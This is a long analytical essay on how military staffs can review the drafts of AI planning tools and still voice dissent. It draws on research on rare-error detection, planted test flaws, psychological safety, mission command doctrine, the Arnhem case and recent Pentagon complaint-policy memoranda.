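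A better line might read, "Logistics checked the weight of the bridge trucks against this morning's road report. The northern road cannot carry them." An officer can sign "reviewed" out of habit, but would have to invent a fact to write this without looking, which most officers who sign out of habit would not do. The line also tells the colonel what the check found. The brigade could also borrow New Zealand's idea and have each reviewer say at step 5 what he or she checked and against what. The staff would then record what the reviewers found instead of only that a review took place.

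### Why people miss rare errors

A reviewer who reads every plan honestly may still miss a bad one when bad plans are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a tool, as a baggage screener looks for a weapon. People missed the tool 7% of the time when it was in half the images and 30% of the time when it was in 1% of them. They had learned that it was rarely there, so they gave up searching sooner.

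Other psychologists later found that many of these misses disappeared if people could correct their last answer. In those cases they had seen the tool but pressed "no" out of habit. Wolfe and his colleagues then made the task more like real baggage screening, and people still missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves. They missed fewer after short sessions with many targets and immediate feedback.

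Searching a picture is different from reading a plan. The logistics officer would find the weak road by knowing the road, not by scanning a page. But the part about expectation probably carries over, and it gets worse as the AI improves. If one AI plan in 50 has a serious flaw and the brigade makes 20 plans a year, the chance of a year without any serious flaw is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

In two years out of three, a reviewer who signs everything unread will have the same perfect record as one who checks every figure, so neither the colonel nor the reviewers can learn from experience which reviewers are any good.

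### Planting errors on purpose

Airports have long dealt with this by using software to insert images of guns or bombs into the X-rays of passengers' real bags. Screeners who raise the alarm learn that the image was a test, and those who let the bag through learn what they missed. The planted images make threats less rare, give feedback and produce a score for each screener, but experienced screeners may come to recognise them.

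A senior surgeon in one children's surgery department tested the time-out by secretly reading out a wrong detail, such as the wrong name, side of the body or allergy, in 120 randomly chosen cases out of 1,800 operations over 16 months. The team pointed out 54% of the errors. Anaesthetists made most of the corrections, trainee surgeons made 6% and medical students 1%. The surgeon led these time-outs with the team in the room, so they would not have looked like box-ticking to an observer. The test can't show how many people noticed an error and kept quiet, which depends more on team climate than on attention.

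A brigade could plant flaws in its AI tool's drafts, modeled on mistakes that section chiefs caught at Fort Polk, such as wrong travel times. One officer would hold a sealed list of the flaws and remove them all before the colonel approves anything. Exercises are the safest place for this, because a planted flaw that reached a real order could kill people.

A score based on only a few planted flaws is imprecise. Suppose the staff catches 8 of 10 in a month. The 95% interval for its true catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%, so the staff could be mediocre or excellent. A staff that really catches 44% of flaws would score 8 or better about one time in 40, and a staff that catches 97% would score 8 or worse about as rarely. With 40 caught out of 50, the interval narrows to 66% to 90%, and with 80 out of 100 it is 71% to 87%.

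A month of tests proves little, and so does a drop from eight catches to six the next month. A division could pool the results of several brigades over a year to learn whether reviews work in general. A single brigade would get more from the feedback, because an officer who has just missed a false travel time will probably check the next one.

### Signs that a safeguard still works

In some hospitals, completion rates did not show that the checklist had become a ritual, so a military headquarters should look at what its safeguards produce. ECRI (2016) describes a children's hospital that counted "good catches", errors stopped before they reached the patient, and found more of them as its teams used the checklist better. A military staff could watch for three similar signs, though each could be gamed.

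| Sign | How a headquarters could fake it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Plans change after review | The plans section leaves small faults for reviewers to fix, or a reviewer moves a timing by ten minutes and counts it | Count only changes to the site, the forces or the main timings, and ask the officer who proposed each one to explain it |
| Officers log objections and get answers | Section heads log trivial objections, or the executive officer talks people out of logging serious ones so that none goes unanswered | An officer from another headquarters reads a sample and privately asks the objectors whether the answer dealt with their point |
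| Staff catch planted flaws | Whoever plants them chooses easy ones, or warns a friend | Someone outside the brigade takes flaws from real plans and tells one person |

The numbers are hard to interpret separately. If no plan changes for three months, the AI may be good or the reviewers may not be checking carefully. If the staff also catches most of the planted flaws in that period, it becomes more likely that the AI is good. If the log of objections is empty too, someone should observe a planning session. AHRQ's *Appendix I. Checklist Observation Tool and FAQs* advises hospitals to use an observer from outside the team and to watch as many teams as possible. Staff will behave better while being observed, as hospital teams may have done in 2008, so a poor session is much stronger evidence of how they usually work than a good one.

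Lines on a form that have never changed a plan may be worth removing, since they teach people to skim. But removal can't be automatic. Surgical sponge counts are nearly always right, yet the rare wrong count can kill a patient. Before dropping a line, the staff could plant the flaw it is meant to catch and see whether anyone notices.

Planted flaws can also do harm. An officer who finds that the northern road can't carry the bridge trucks may assume this is another test and not press the point when the plans officer dismisses it. So everyone should treat each flaw as real until the officer with the sealed list says it was planted, which should happen only after the staff has worked out what to do about it.

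## Whether people dare to speak

Planting flaws tests whether officers notice mistakes, but it shows much less about whether an officer who notices one will tell a colonel who likes the plan.

In January 2003 Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, feared that debris had damaged the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. He wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, and drafted an email saying it was wrong not to ask for them. It cited NASA posters that told staff to say so if something wasn't safe. He never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. He also kept quiet at a meeting of the mission's managers. Eight days after the meeting the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The University of Washington's *Creating a Climate of Learning and Innovation in Organizations* recounts his explanation that he "just couldn't do it", because he was "too low down" and the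 head of the management team was "way up here".

Rocha had formed his own judgment and put it in writing, which is all a human-first rule requires, but his judgment still didn't reach the people who could act on it.

### Measuring psychological safety

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines psychological safety as a shared belief that a team is safe for interpersonal risk taking. Members of such a team are confident that the others will not embarrass, reject or punish them for speaking up. This differs from the closeness that Janis blamed for groupthink.

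She studied 51 teams at an office-furniture company. Their 427 members rated seven statements from 1 to 7, including "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." About 39% of the variation in the ratings was between teams, so safety seems to be partly a property of the team, not only of the person. Managers outside each team, who received its work, rated its performance.

Members of safer teams reported more of what Edmondson calls learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback, discussing errors and testing assumptions. The correlation was 0.80, and 0.60 when the outside managers rated the learning behaviour instead. Safety correlated with the outside ratings of performance at 0.47, or about 22% of the variation. When Edmondson controlled for learning behaviour, safety no longer significantly predicted performance. That fits the idea that safety helps only because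 people use it to ask questions and correct mistakes.

A worker in one safer team, which stained furniture parts, said that when colleagues further down the line pointed out drips, the team now thanked them and fixed the part. Under an earlier leader, the team had looked for faults in whoever complained. When team members had doubts about a part, they asked people from outside the team to look at it without telling them what the doubt was, so that the judgment would be independent. In a less safe team, which produced brochures, a member said the leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well".

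Edmondson had come to the idea through an earlier study of hospital nursing teams. She expected better teams to make fewer medication errors, but found that they reported more. Her explanation was that they were more willing to admit them. A nurse in one team said that staff were never afraid to tell the nurse manager, while a nurse in another team at the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" The study was small, and nobody can count the errors that nurses hid. But it is a good reason not to assume that a brigade is doing well because its log contains no objections.

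### What the correlations leave open

Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. The correlations below are adjusted for measurement error.

| What the researchers compared with psychological safety | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Learning behaviour, individuals | 0.62 |
| Sharing information, individuals | 0.52 |
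| Speaking up, individuals | 0.31 |
| Task performance, individuals | 0.43 |
| Task performance, groups | 0.29 |

A correlation of 0.31 between feeling safe and speaking up is moderate. As a rough illustration, suppose that half the officers on a staff feel safe and that half speak up about a problem. About 66% of those who feel safe would then speak up, compared with 34% of the others. That is a large difference, but about a third of the officers who feel safe would still stay silent.

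The link between psychological safety and performance is weaker than it looks. For individuals, the correlation was 0.40 when somebody judged the performance and 0.07 when the measure was objective, such as a course result. Published studies found a correlation of 0.54 and unpublished ones 0.19, which suggests that weak results often go unpublished. Only 13% of the correlations compared answers from different sources. In the rest, both answers came from the same source, so a cheerful person could report both a safe team and good work.

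Even a perfect set of correlations would not show whether safety leads people to speak up or whether people feel safe because they have spoken up before and nothing bad happened. A good colonel might also produce both. Edmondson makes the same point about her own survey, which she took at a single moment. Safety can also change quickly. In one study that Frazier and colleagues cite, people's ratings taken six weeks apart correlated at only 0.27, so a new commander may learn little about the current staff from an annual climate survey.

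There is little evidence about soldiers. According to a summary of *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*, all 217 studies in the review relied on self-reports, none observed behaviour, and fewer than 5% sampled military or paramilitary groups. *Investigating voice in action teams*, a review of research on speaking up in teams such as flight crews and surgical teams, found 26 studies, 22 from health care and two from the military.

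One study in that review (McClean et al., 2018) followed teams of West Point cadets preparing for a competition. Cadets who suggested improvements gained status and were more likely to emerge as leaders, and men gained more than women. Cadets who pointed out problems saw no such gains. This gives the logistics officer another reason to propose the southern crossing as well as object to the northern one. But the cadets were peers, so the findings may not apply to a captain whose main worry is how a colonel will react.

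### Rank and what leaders do about it

Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making it safe*, surveyed 1,440 staff at 23 intensive care units for newborns in the United States and Canada. Physicians felt safest, nurses less so, and respiratory therapists least. Judging by the published averages, physicians scored about half a point higher than the others on a seven-point scale. The units differed more from each other than the professions did. A unit one standard deviation above the average scored about a point higher than one a standard deviation below it.

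Part of the difference seems to come from leader inclusiveness, meaning words and deeds by which leaders invite and appreciate other people's contributions. Nurses and therapists rated their physicians on it, because leaders are poor judges of their own openness. In units with more inclusive physicians, staff felt safer, the gap in how safe high- and low-status staff felt was smaller, and staff were keener to work on improving care. Workload did not significantly predict their enthusiasm, which is mildly encouraging for a busy headquarters.

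Nembhard and Edmondson argue that a leader needs both to invite people to speak and to show appreciation when they do. Without a clear invitation, juniors go by their past experience of nobody asking. If the leader invites them to speak but responds badly, they learn that the invitation meant little. NASA's posters invited people to speak up, but Rocha judged the managers by how they had behaved. In the brigade, "Logistics, what would stop the trucks on the northern road?" is a better invitation than "Any questions?", and sending an engineer to check a reported problem shows more appreciation than saying thank you.

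The survey doesn't prove that the physicians' behaviour caused any of this. Only 46% of invited staff took part, and the outcome measured was enthusiasm for improvement projects, not speaking up. Nurses who already felt safe may also have described their physicians more kindly.

Mona Weiss and colleagues (2018) analysed what hospital teams said during simulated emergencies. Nurses spoke up more when the senior doctor leading the team explicitly invited and appreciated their views. Among junior doctors, who shared the leader's profession, the leader's use of "we" mattered more. If military headquarters are similar, a colonel who encourages other infantry officers to speak up by saying "we" may still have to ask the logistics captain directly for an opinion.

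### Training people to speak up

A commander could also train junior staff to speak up. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a 2014 review, describes two studies in which trainee doctors spoke up more after training, and three in which more people said afterwards that they felt able to. The second result is weaker evidence, since people who have just taken a course may know which answer is expected. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) still found little research on such programmes in their systematic review of interventions to improve psychological safety and speaking up.

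In one of the more rigorous trials, Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to a workshop on speaking up or to a control group, then put them in a simulated operation where a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each did something questionable. Those who had taken the workshop did not challenge these colleagues significantly more often. With about 35 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. But the participants were fully qualified doctors, so the result suggests that seniority and a short course don't guarantee candour.

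Their reasons for staying silent included uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and fear of the consequences. Things that helped them speak included a set form of words and a second opinion. So a road report would help the logistics officer persuade the colonel, and would also make the officer certain enough to speak.

The 2014 review separates the perceived safety of speaking up from its perceived efficacy, meaning whether it will do any good. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway*, on nurses who raise concerns about patients, also names perceived lack of impact as a barrier alongside fear of retribution. A simple model shows why both matter. Let *p* be the chance that an objection changes the plan, *B* the value the officer puts on changing it, *q* the chance of angering the colonel and *C* the cost of doing so.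 The officer speaks if

*p* × *B* > *q* × *C*

Suppose *B* is 100, *C* is 50, *p* is 10% and *q* is 30%. The expected benefit is 10 and the expected cost is 15, so the officer keeps quiet. Halving the risk of anger cuts the expected cost to 7.5, and the officer speaks. Doubling the chance of changing the plan also works, because it raises the expected benefit to 20. Officers don't do this sum in a meeting, and Rocha's "couldn't" does not sound like a calculation. But in this model, a kinder colonel who never changes a plan may hear as little dissent as a harsh one who does.

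### Whether safety has to come first

People who promote psychological safety often claim that a team needs it before any procedure for dissent can work, and some evidence supports them. The juniors whose objections an AI relayed anonymously felt less comfortable speaking, so a procedure can fail to produce psychological safety and may reduce it. Employees at several American agencies rarely used official dissent channels and feared reprisal. Procedures can also replace open disagreement. *South Korean Nurses' Experiences of Speaking up for Patient Safety* found that nurses relied mainly on the official reporting system instead of speaking up directly. A report filed afterwards may help the next patient, but military planners need to hear an objection before the brigade acts.

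The opposite view is that procedures make dissent safe by making it part of the job, as when every section head has to fill in the non-concurrence form. In the model, that lowers *q*, and requiring the colonel to reply probably raises *p*.

Frazier and colleagues' data fit this view. Role clarity, or knowing what others expect of you, correlated with safety at 0.63 among individuals, compared with 0.44 for good relations with leaders. In countries where people are uncomfortable with uncertainty and value formal rules, safety was more closely related to the design of people's work than to their leaders. The same may be true of a headquarters, which also runs on formal rules, but this finding is about countries, and each figure behind it rests on only four samples. The studies also didn't measure whether anyone's role included dissent.

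The strong claim that people must feel safe before they speak up looks wrong. Many people speak up without feeling safe, and correlations can't show that safety must come first. Edmondson herself suggests that a loop is likely, in which people take a risk, the team doesn't punish them, and they feel safer next time. She also thinks that teams with little learning behaviour tend to stay that way unless somebody intervenes. If so, a headquarters that waits for staff to feel safe before changing its procedures could wait a long time.

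How safe officers must feel for a procedure to work probably depends on whether they have to volunteer. A dissent channel or a call for questions depends on one person standing out, and may produce nothing if the staff are frightened. Requiring a page or a non-concurrence form from every section will produce something even from a frightened staff. The students who exchanged facts before preferences also chose better without first building trust, though they had no careers at stake.

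A compulsory form cannot make officers write what they think. On a frightened staff, the logistics officer may write "concur" and mention the road in private. The colonel's response to the first serious objection therefore matters a great deal. If the colonel rebukes the officer who wrote it, every section will still hand in its form, but they will all write "concur". Officers also judge the risk from signals from above the brigade, including the Pentagon's 2025 memoranda on complaints against leaders.

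Commanders should also be careful when they encourage psychological safety, because staff who feel safe admitting a mistake may also feel safe agreeing to hide one. Frazier and colleagues cite a study in which psychological safety made teams more likely to cheat if their members judged actions mainly by their results.

### When the colonel has praised the tool

An AI tool could make disagreement easier, because saying that it lacks this morning's road report criticises nobody in the room. But if the colonel opened the meeting by calling the tool the best planner on the staff, the same remark contradicts the colonel, and *q* rises even though the condition of the road has not changed.

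A 2025 study by Byung-Jik Kim and colleagues gives some reason for concern. They surveyed South Korean employees in three waves and found that people felt less psychologically safe in organisations that had adopted more AI. The link was weaker when employees considered their leaders ethical. The study covers AI at work in general and cannot prove that AI caused the difference. People in the three-person chat groups described earlier, where a hidden AI teammate kept challenging them, also felt less safe. Those groups were closer to a team discussion, but nobody in them had the authority to praise the AI or punish a critic.

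A brigade exercise could test whether a colonel's praise for an AI tool affects junior officers' willingness to speak up. Some colonels would praise the tool at the start, others would say nothing about it, and the rest would name a mistake it had recently made. In every run, one junior officer would have a document showing that the tool's recommended route was unusable. Observers would record whether that officer told the colonel, how soon and how plainly.

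*Selected Abstracts from the 27th Annual Meeting*, from a European medical simulation society, includes a useful model for such a test. Jan Schmutz and colleagues had a doctor deliberately break minor hygiene rules in front of anaesthesia teams, before and after training. Half the teams learned only about hygiene, while the others also practised speaking up. The design measures what people do in front of a senior colleague, which a questionnaire can't. In the brigade version, the colonel would have to know about the experiment beforehand, so that a captain who spoke up was not punished for it later.

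Until somebody runs such a test, a colonel can both praise the tool's speed and name a limit: "It saved us three hours, but it hasn't seen today's road report. What else is missing?" Officers can then correct the tool without contradicting the colonel. This works only if the colonel means it. If the logistics officer answers that the northern road won't carry the bridge trucks, and the colonel replies that the tool has probably allowed for that, the other section heads will learn not to offer corrections.

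## Candour and obedience in mission command

A colonel who answers the logistics officer like that is ignoring the Army's own doctrine, which says officers should tell the commander what they think before a decision and carry the decision out afterwards, even if they argued against it.

### What the manuals ask for

The U.S. Army's manual on mission command, *ADP 6-0*, lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Mutual trust means, for example, that a colonel relies on a captain to do the job and the captain relies on the colonel for support. Disciplined initiative means that subordinates have a duty to act on their own when the order no longer fits the situation, as long as they serve the commander's purpose.

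In one of the manual's historical examples, Grant ordered Sherman in 1864 to break up the Confederate army in front of him. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan early.

The current edition dates from August 2019. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) presented it as reflecting lessons since 2012. An article in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, compares the two definitions. The 2012 definition described mission command as an exercise of authority "by the commander" to enable initiative. The newer one omits the commander and describes an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making", with the qualification "appropriate to the situation". That qualification lets a colonel keep tight control of a river crossing, for example, where several units depend on one bridge.

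These principles mainly describe how a commander deals with subordinate commanders. The manuals more relevant to candour inside a headquarters are ADP 6-22, on leadership, and FM 6-0, on staffs. ADP 6-22 describes a good leader as one who encourages minority viewpoints and guards against groupthink. FM 6-0 tells staff officers to put full effort into recommendations they expect the commander to reject, because unpopular ideas help commanders decide.

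Under British doctrine, commanders similarly explain what they want to achieve and why, then use as few controls as they can. The Ministry of Defence went further on candour after the Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war, which found that nobody had properly challenged flawed intelligence. Its 2018 handbook, *The Good Operation*, asks staff to offer "reasonable challenge" and leaders to welcome it. Like the American manuals, the handbook describes good conduct but does not guarantee dissenters an answer.

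### Argue first, then carry it out

The US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* (1997) says subordinates have a duty to give their honest opinion until the commander decides, and must then support the decision as if it were their own. It also warns seniors against hiding behind their rank.

Obedience after the commander has decided matters in practice because even a poor plan that everyone follows may be safer than two good plans carried out at once. If a colonel chooses the northern crossing and the logistics officer quietly sends the bridge trucks south, the infantry will be on the far bank without a bridge.

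Candour depends on the staff having a real chance to argue. The river-crossing staff might first see the AI's northern option in a briefing, after the colonel has already approved it in private. An officer who objects then looks disloyal, although nobody had asked for the staff's opinion. Commanders who want obedience after a decision need to make clear when the staff can argue and when the argument ends.

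In May 2017, General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, told an audience at the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, that subordinates should feel free to disobey a specific order if that was the way to accomplish its purpose. He called this "disciplined disobedience". He reasoned that units in a future war would be scattered and often out of contact, so a leader who waited for new instructions might wait too long.

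ADP 6-0 already gives commanders some room to depart from orders that no longer fit the situation, provided they tell their superior as soon as they can. On that reading, Milley was restating doctrine provocatively. Critics of the phrase can reply that military law still punishes disobedience and that a subordinate seldom knows why a superior gave an order. A battalion told to hold an apparently useless hill may be protecting another battalion's flank. If each of three battalions has an independent 10% chance of departing from the plan, all three will follow it only about 73% of the time (0.9³).

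The two sides mainly disagree about who bears the risk of a wrong judgment. An officer who disobeys may get a medal if he wins or face a court-martial if he loses. Most officers would notice that, so a general's speech probably does little to make them bolder. The best test seems to be whether the subordinate could have called first. A battalion commander who finds the northern road blocked and has a working radio should ask the brigade for permission to use another.

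Disciplined disobedience is even less useful to a staff officer. The logistics officer commands none of the battalions and works down the hall from the colonel. Unless the order is unlawful, that officer can legitimately change the plan only by persuading somebody. For unlawful orders, ADP 6-22 advises asking for clarification and then seeking legal advice.

### The intelligence officer before Arnhem

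In September 1944 the Allies planned to drop airborne troops at a series of Dutch bridges, the farthest over the Rhine at Arnhem. Major Brian Urquhart, aged 25, was the chief intelligence officer of the British airborne corps. He feared German armour was near the landing areas and asked for low-level photographs, which showed tanks. By his account, he took them to his commander, Lieutenant-General Frederick Browning, who treated them as unimportant. The corps's senior doctor then told Urquhart that he was exhausted and sent him on sick leave. The landings began on 17 September. More than 10,000 men landed near Arnhem, and about 2,400 escaped back across the river.

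Cornelius Ryan made the story famous in *A Bridge Too Far* (1974), and Urquhart told it again in his memoirs. Both versions depend heavily on Urquhart, and Browning died in 1965 without giving his side. The historian Sebastian Ritchie later traced what is probably one of the photographs and concluded that the tanks were older models from a training unit, not from the SS panzer divisions that defeated the landing. Other intelligence, including decrypted German messages, had placed those divisions in the area.

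Urquhart was probably right about the danger and partly wrong about his best evidence. Browning could have asked whose tanks were in the photographs, and the answer might have weakened them as evidence while drawing attention to the decrypts. Urquhart had formed his own judgment and taken it to his commander, as the manuals now advise, but it changed nothing. By then the Allies had cancelled several airborne operations and were eager to launch one, and a single major could do little to stop them.

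### Reports that nobody believes

Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the Army War College published the best-known study of candour in the US Army, *Lying to Ourselves*, in 2015. They found that officers routinely signed off on requirements they had not met. An earlier study by Wong had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Few commanders reported that they had not completed it all, although doing so was impossible. Many of the officers saw signing off anyway as part of the job rather than as lying.

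Wong and Gerras relied on discussions with officers, so they could not estimate how many reports were false. Officers who had come to accept the practice may have overstated how common it was. The training-day calculation, however, doesn't depend on anyone's memory. In a 2013 paper, they had also reported that War College students scored lower than the general population on openness, a personality trait linked to considering new ideas, and that those chosen for brigade command scored lower still. Colonels like the one at the river crossing may therefore find it harder than most people to listen to dissent.

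Wong and Gerras wanted the Army to admit the problem, impose fewer requirements and have its leaders report truthfully themselves. The Army has since acted mostly on the requirements. In 2018 its secretary, Mark Esper, removed some mandatory training. On 30 September 2025 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (formerly secretary of defense), signed a batch of memoranda, collected in the Department of War's *Secretary of War Announced Memorandums* (2025). One ordered the services to cut mandatory training not directly linked to fighting. Another, on beards, added yearly training to check that gas masks fit and told units to report completion rates. The cuts make it easier to report honestly, but they don't reward anyone for doing so.

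False reporting matters more once an AI planning tool uses the reports as input. When a battalion reports that 90% of its trucks are running, an experienced logistics officer may know that the real figure is about 70% and plan for that. The tool will use 90% unless someone corrects the figure. Its plan may then fail because of a number that no one in the room believed. Correcting the number means admitting in front of the colonel that the brigade's reports are unreliable, which takes more nerve than disputing the tool's arithmetic.

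### The memorandum on complaints

The same batch includes a memorandum on inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct and waste. It is the clearest recent signal about how the Pentagon treats people who speak against their leaders. Its main provisions are:

- Inspectors assess a complaint's credibility within seven duty days of receiving it, then either close it or open an investigation.
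- They close complaints filed more than a year after the event unless there is compelling new evidence, and repeat complaints that contain no new facts.
- The services set up procedures to identify and track people who file several complaints that are frivolous, knowingly false or lacking credible evidence. Lying in a complaint can be a crime under military law.
- Complainants, the people they accuse and those people's commanders get an update every 14 days.
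- An investigation alone should not normally block anyone's promotion.

The memorandum never mentions anonymity, although The Independent's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog* reported that the memorandum required inspectors to identify everyone who complains. A separate memorandum of the same date, on discrimination and harassment complaints, replaces anonymous reports with confidential ones, in which an official knows the complainant's name but protects it.

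Hegseth had explained his reasons that April in a video quoted by Task & Purpose. He said that complaints "that can't be verified" were ending careers, and he called his remedy the "No More Walking On Eggshells Policy". According to ThePrint, officials who spoke to Reuters agreed that some people use complaints to settle scores. Candour is also a reasonable argument for the policy, because a colonel who fears a baseless complaint may avoid telling a weak officer the truth.

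Don Christensen, a former chief prosecutor for the Air Force, told The Independent that he knew of no data showing a crisis of serial complaints. Rachel VanLandingham, a former Air Force lawyer, feared a major chilling effect on troops who want to report harassment, bullying or racism, and cited surveys in which service members said they feared their own chain of command. Faith Williams of the Project on Government Oversight had a more mixed view. She thought the credibility check and regular updates could help, but the focus on repeat complainants stood out to her, according to Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025). House Democrats noted in a letter published by House Oversight Democrats that inspectors must already notify complainants and Congress when a reprisal case takes more than 180 days.

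Critics also distrusted the timing because the inspector general was investigating Hegseth for sharing military plans on the messaging app Signal. The Star's *'Assault on oversight'* (2025) reports that President Trump had fired at least 17 inspectors general across the government that year. The Senate confirmed Platte Moring, Trump's choice for Pentagon inspector general, in December, according to the Department of War Office of Inspector General (2026).

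The memorandum also asks the services to explore using AI, "with human oversight", to sort complaints and meet the seven-day deadline. An inspector with many complaints and a week to decide could easily accept a machine's label of "non-credible", just as a hurried planner accepts a route that AI recommends. Reading the complaint before seeing the label would give the inspector some protection against this.

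### What changed in 2026

The services have since written the policy into their own rules. STL.News' *Army IG Overhaul Restores Command Authority* (2026) describes an Army directive of 19 March that adopts the seven-day check. When an inspector refers a credible complaint to a command, the commander usually makes a separate assessment and decides what to do. Credible information must be attributable or corroborated and must raise a real factual question. An unsigned complaint would presumably need corroboration, which a lieutenant who is afraid to sign may not be able to supply.

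*Army ends anonymous reporting for harassment complaints* (Nieberg, 2026) reported in August that soldiers would no longer be able to report discrimination anonymously once the Army publishes its new regulation, though they could still report hazing, bullying and sexual harassment that way. The Navy stopped treating anonymous harassment reports as formal equal-opportunity complaints, according to *Navy restricts process for anonymously reporting harassment and discrimination* (Ceder, 2026).

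Hegseth then announced a wider limit on 6 October. According to *Hegseth orders Pentagon overhaul of inspector-general complaint rules* (2026), a short report from the local Ohio outlet J News Network, inspectors will consider anonymous complaints only if they allege fraud, waste or abuse, or contain specific, credible evidence of serious wrongdoing or danger to the public. The official wording may be narrower or broader.

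None of these rules covers planning advice, so the logistics officer has the same right as before to say that the northern road is too weak. Any wider effect would come from what officers infer. For example, a captain who hears that the Pentagon keeps records on people who complain repeatedly may decide to object less often at briefings. When the policy was new, the critics predicted only that it would discourage misconduct reports. A division that logs staff objections could compare the numbers from before and after the changes to see whether planners now object less often.

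One episode in 2026 suggests that senior officers, at least, still put their disagreement in writing. Hegseth had ordered some troops to stay longer in the Middle East during the conflict with Iran. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Launches Desperate Cover-Up After Bombshell Leak*, relaying the Washington Post, reports that the Navy's top admiral and the leaders of three regional commands responded with formal "non-concurs". They entered them in the Secretary of Defense Orders Book, a record on a classified network that commanders and their staffs use for urgent decisions.

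Unnamed sources described the entries to the Post, and the Pentagon then removed documents connected with the book from the network. A former official said far fewer people would now have direct access. A Pentagon spokesman did not deny the removal and said the department handles such decisions through secure channels. The account rests on anonymous sources, and nobody has linked the removal to the complaints policy.

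The four leaders used something close to the form proposed earlier for the brigade, and their objections reached the secretary. The leak then made it harder for other staffs to see a working record. The same conflict between keeping dissent private and letting others learn from it has arisen with the State Department's Dissent Channel. A brigade can avoid some of this conflict by sending an objection only to the units that will cross the river.

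### Whether AI centralises command

Mission command makes sense partly because a distant headquarters knows less than the people on the spot. If an AI tool combines satellite pictures, drone video and every unit's reports, a general may feel better informed than a battalion commander in the field, and start directing that commander's companies. Something similar happened in Vietnam, where helicopters let senior officers circle above a fight and radio orders to junior leaders on the ground.

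AI also makes detailed instructions quick to write. A staff that needed a day to write ten pages had a reason to leave the method to its battalions. With a model that drafts forty pages in minutes, the staff can specify every route and timing. A battalion commander who wants to do something different then has to depart from a written order.

The counterargument is that AI could strengthen mission command by saving people time. The brigade at Fort Polk planned quickly enough to leave its battalions time to plan for themselves, and the tools spared its officers some typing. Battalions can use the same tools, so a small staff could produce its own options and argue for them.

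I find the centralising argument stronger on incentives and the reply stronger on what is possible. A general with a live picture of the river does not have to interfere, but the temptation grows as the picture improves, and the general will not notice the harm until subordinates have stopped making decisions. Networks also fail. The Fort Polk brigade had good connections, but a real enemy would try to cut them, and if it succeeded, battalion commanders would have to decide alone with little recent practice.

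A division could check whether an AI tool is centralising command by counting the tasks and control measures in its orders, and the times it overruled a battalion's choice of method, before and after it adopted the tool. If orders grow longer and battalions get no more time, the tool is centralising command, whatever the division's leaders intended.

### Disagreeing with a machine that has no rank

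The 2019 edition of ADP 6-0, published more than three years before ChatGPT's release, gives no procedure for an officer who disagrees with a model's recommendation. Later guidance on generative AI comes closer to providing one. The Marine Corps, for example, holds users of GenAI.mil accountable for checking its output. An officer who must check an answer must be free to reject it, but the rule does not specify whom to tell or what happens if a superior prefers the model's answer.

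Existing doctrine can fill much of the gap. An AI tool has no rank, so no officer owes it obedience or loyalty. Until the commander approves its option, that option has about the same standing as a new lieutenant's draft, and the staff have a full duty to argue. After approval it is the commander's plan, and the staff have a duty to carry it out, whoever or whatever wrote it. The player in the Army War College's wargame who deferred because the machine had said it was okay was giving the AI tool, Donovan, a commander's authority.

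It is harder to tell a recommendation from an order when software sends instructions straight to units. If the brigade's tool sends the bridge trucks a movement instruction as soon as it picks the northern site, the drivers will treat it as an order, although the colonel has decided nothing and the logistics officer has had no chance to object. The brigade's standing instructions could define the moment of decision by stating that no AI output is an order until a named officer with the authority to issue it has approved it. The logistics officer would then know that objections could be raised until that approval, and the drivers would know whom to call about the road.
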